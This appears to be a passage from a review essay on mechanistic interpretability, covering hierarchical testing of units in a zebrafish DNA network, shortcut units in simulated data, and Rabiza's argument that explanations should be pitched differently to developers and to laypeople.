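Scientists sometimes study a network to learn about the subject it models. For example, *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* examines a zebrafish DNA network that covers 12 cell types. Biologists want to know whether the network relies on motifs, the short DNA patterns that regulatory proteins bind to.

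The method groups similar units into a tree of clusters. It first tests whether a whole layer carries information about differences between cell types. If so, it tests whether smaller and smaller clusters each add information that the rest of the layer doesn't provide. The tests become stricter as the clusters shrink, which limits the chance of even one false finding.

This selected 112 of the network's 352 units. Concept relevance propagation then showed which DNA patterns each one responds to, and many of these matched known motifs. For example, one first-layer unit matched the motif of GATA2, a protein with a known role in the cell type the unit was selected for. The network received no information about motifs in training, so these matches independently support the selection. The support would be stronger if the other 240 units matched known motifs less often. The study did not test whether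 the explanations helped biologists or whether changing the units changed the predictions.

The paper also compares its tests with ranking units by relevance, using simulated data with a known answer. The network used 16 of 32 units, but only eight of those detected patterns that affected the outcome, and the other eight were shortcuts. The eight units with the highest relevance included at least one wrong unit in almost every run and only about half of the right ones. The paper's tests kept the rate of false findings near the intended 5%.

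Whether the ranking failed depends on the question being asked. The network did use the shortcuts, so any explanation of its predictions has to include them, and an auditor would especially want to find them. The shortcuts are errors only for a biologist who wants to know what affects DNA activity. This is a clear example of Kästner and Crook's claim that relevance depends on what a person wants to know.

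### Explanations for different audiences

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* concedes that a mechanistic explanation may be of little use to people without technical training. According to Rabiza, such an explanation can make a system interpretable, so that a trained person can study how inputs become outputs. But it may not make the system comprehensible, which requires words or pictures that the explanation's audience can understand.

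There is some evidence that better components are easier for people to understand. Rabiza cites Anthropic's work on a one-layer transformer, in which a blinded human evaluator rated learned features as much more interpretable than neurons. But a high interpretability rating does not show that people can use a component to make decisions. Automatic descriptions of components may also be of limited use, because they assume background knowledge that readers may not have.

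Rabiza's proposed solution is to explain different levels of a mechanism to different people. Developers could study individual components to find errors, while users get a simpler account of the larger parts. The evidence for this comes from LIME, which is not a mechanistic method. LIME's creators found that experts could handle complex explanations and that laypeople preferred a short list of weighted features, though some participants were computer science graduates. Rabiza therefore calls for studies of how different groups understand mechanistic explanations.

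Many people affected by AI will never need to know about its components. Someone refused a loan probably wants to know what they could change to get a different decision, and existing methods can already identify those changes. Kästner and Crook suggest that the public can benefit indirectly from mechanistic research, since people often trust a technology because they believe someone understands it deeply. The European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to understand those systems' capacities and limitations well enough to notice problems and intervene.

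This kind of trust is only as reliable as the experts' understanding, which laypeople can't easily check. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety. CRANE is a small example, since its summary of the results for Chinese is more positive than its table.

Rabiza's concession therefore holds for circuit diagrams and lists of heads, but it may be too pessimistic about the conclusions experts draw from them. For example, researchers learned that CLIP may treat a written word like the object it names. Airport staff could understand that and look out for misleading labels without knowing what a neuron is. Researchers could test whether this explanation helps by giving it to one group and a heatmap to another, then asking both to predict how CLIP will classify new photographs.
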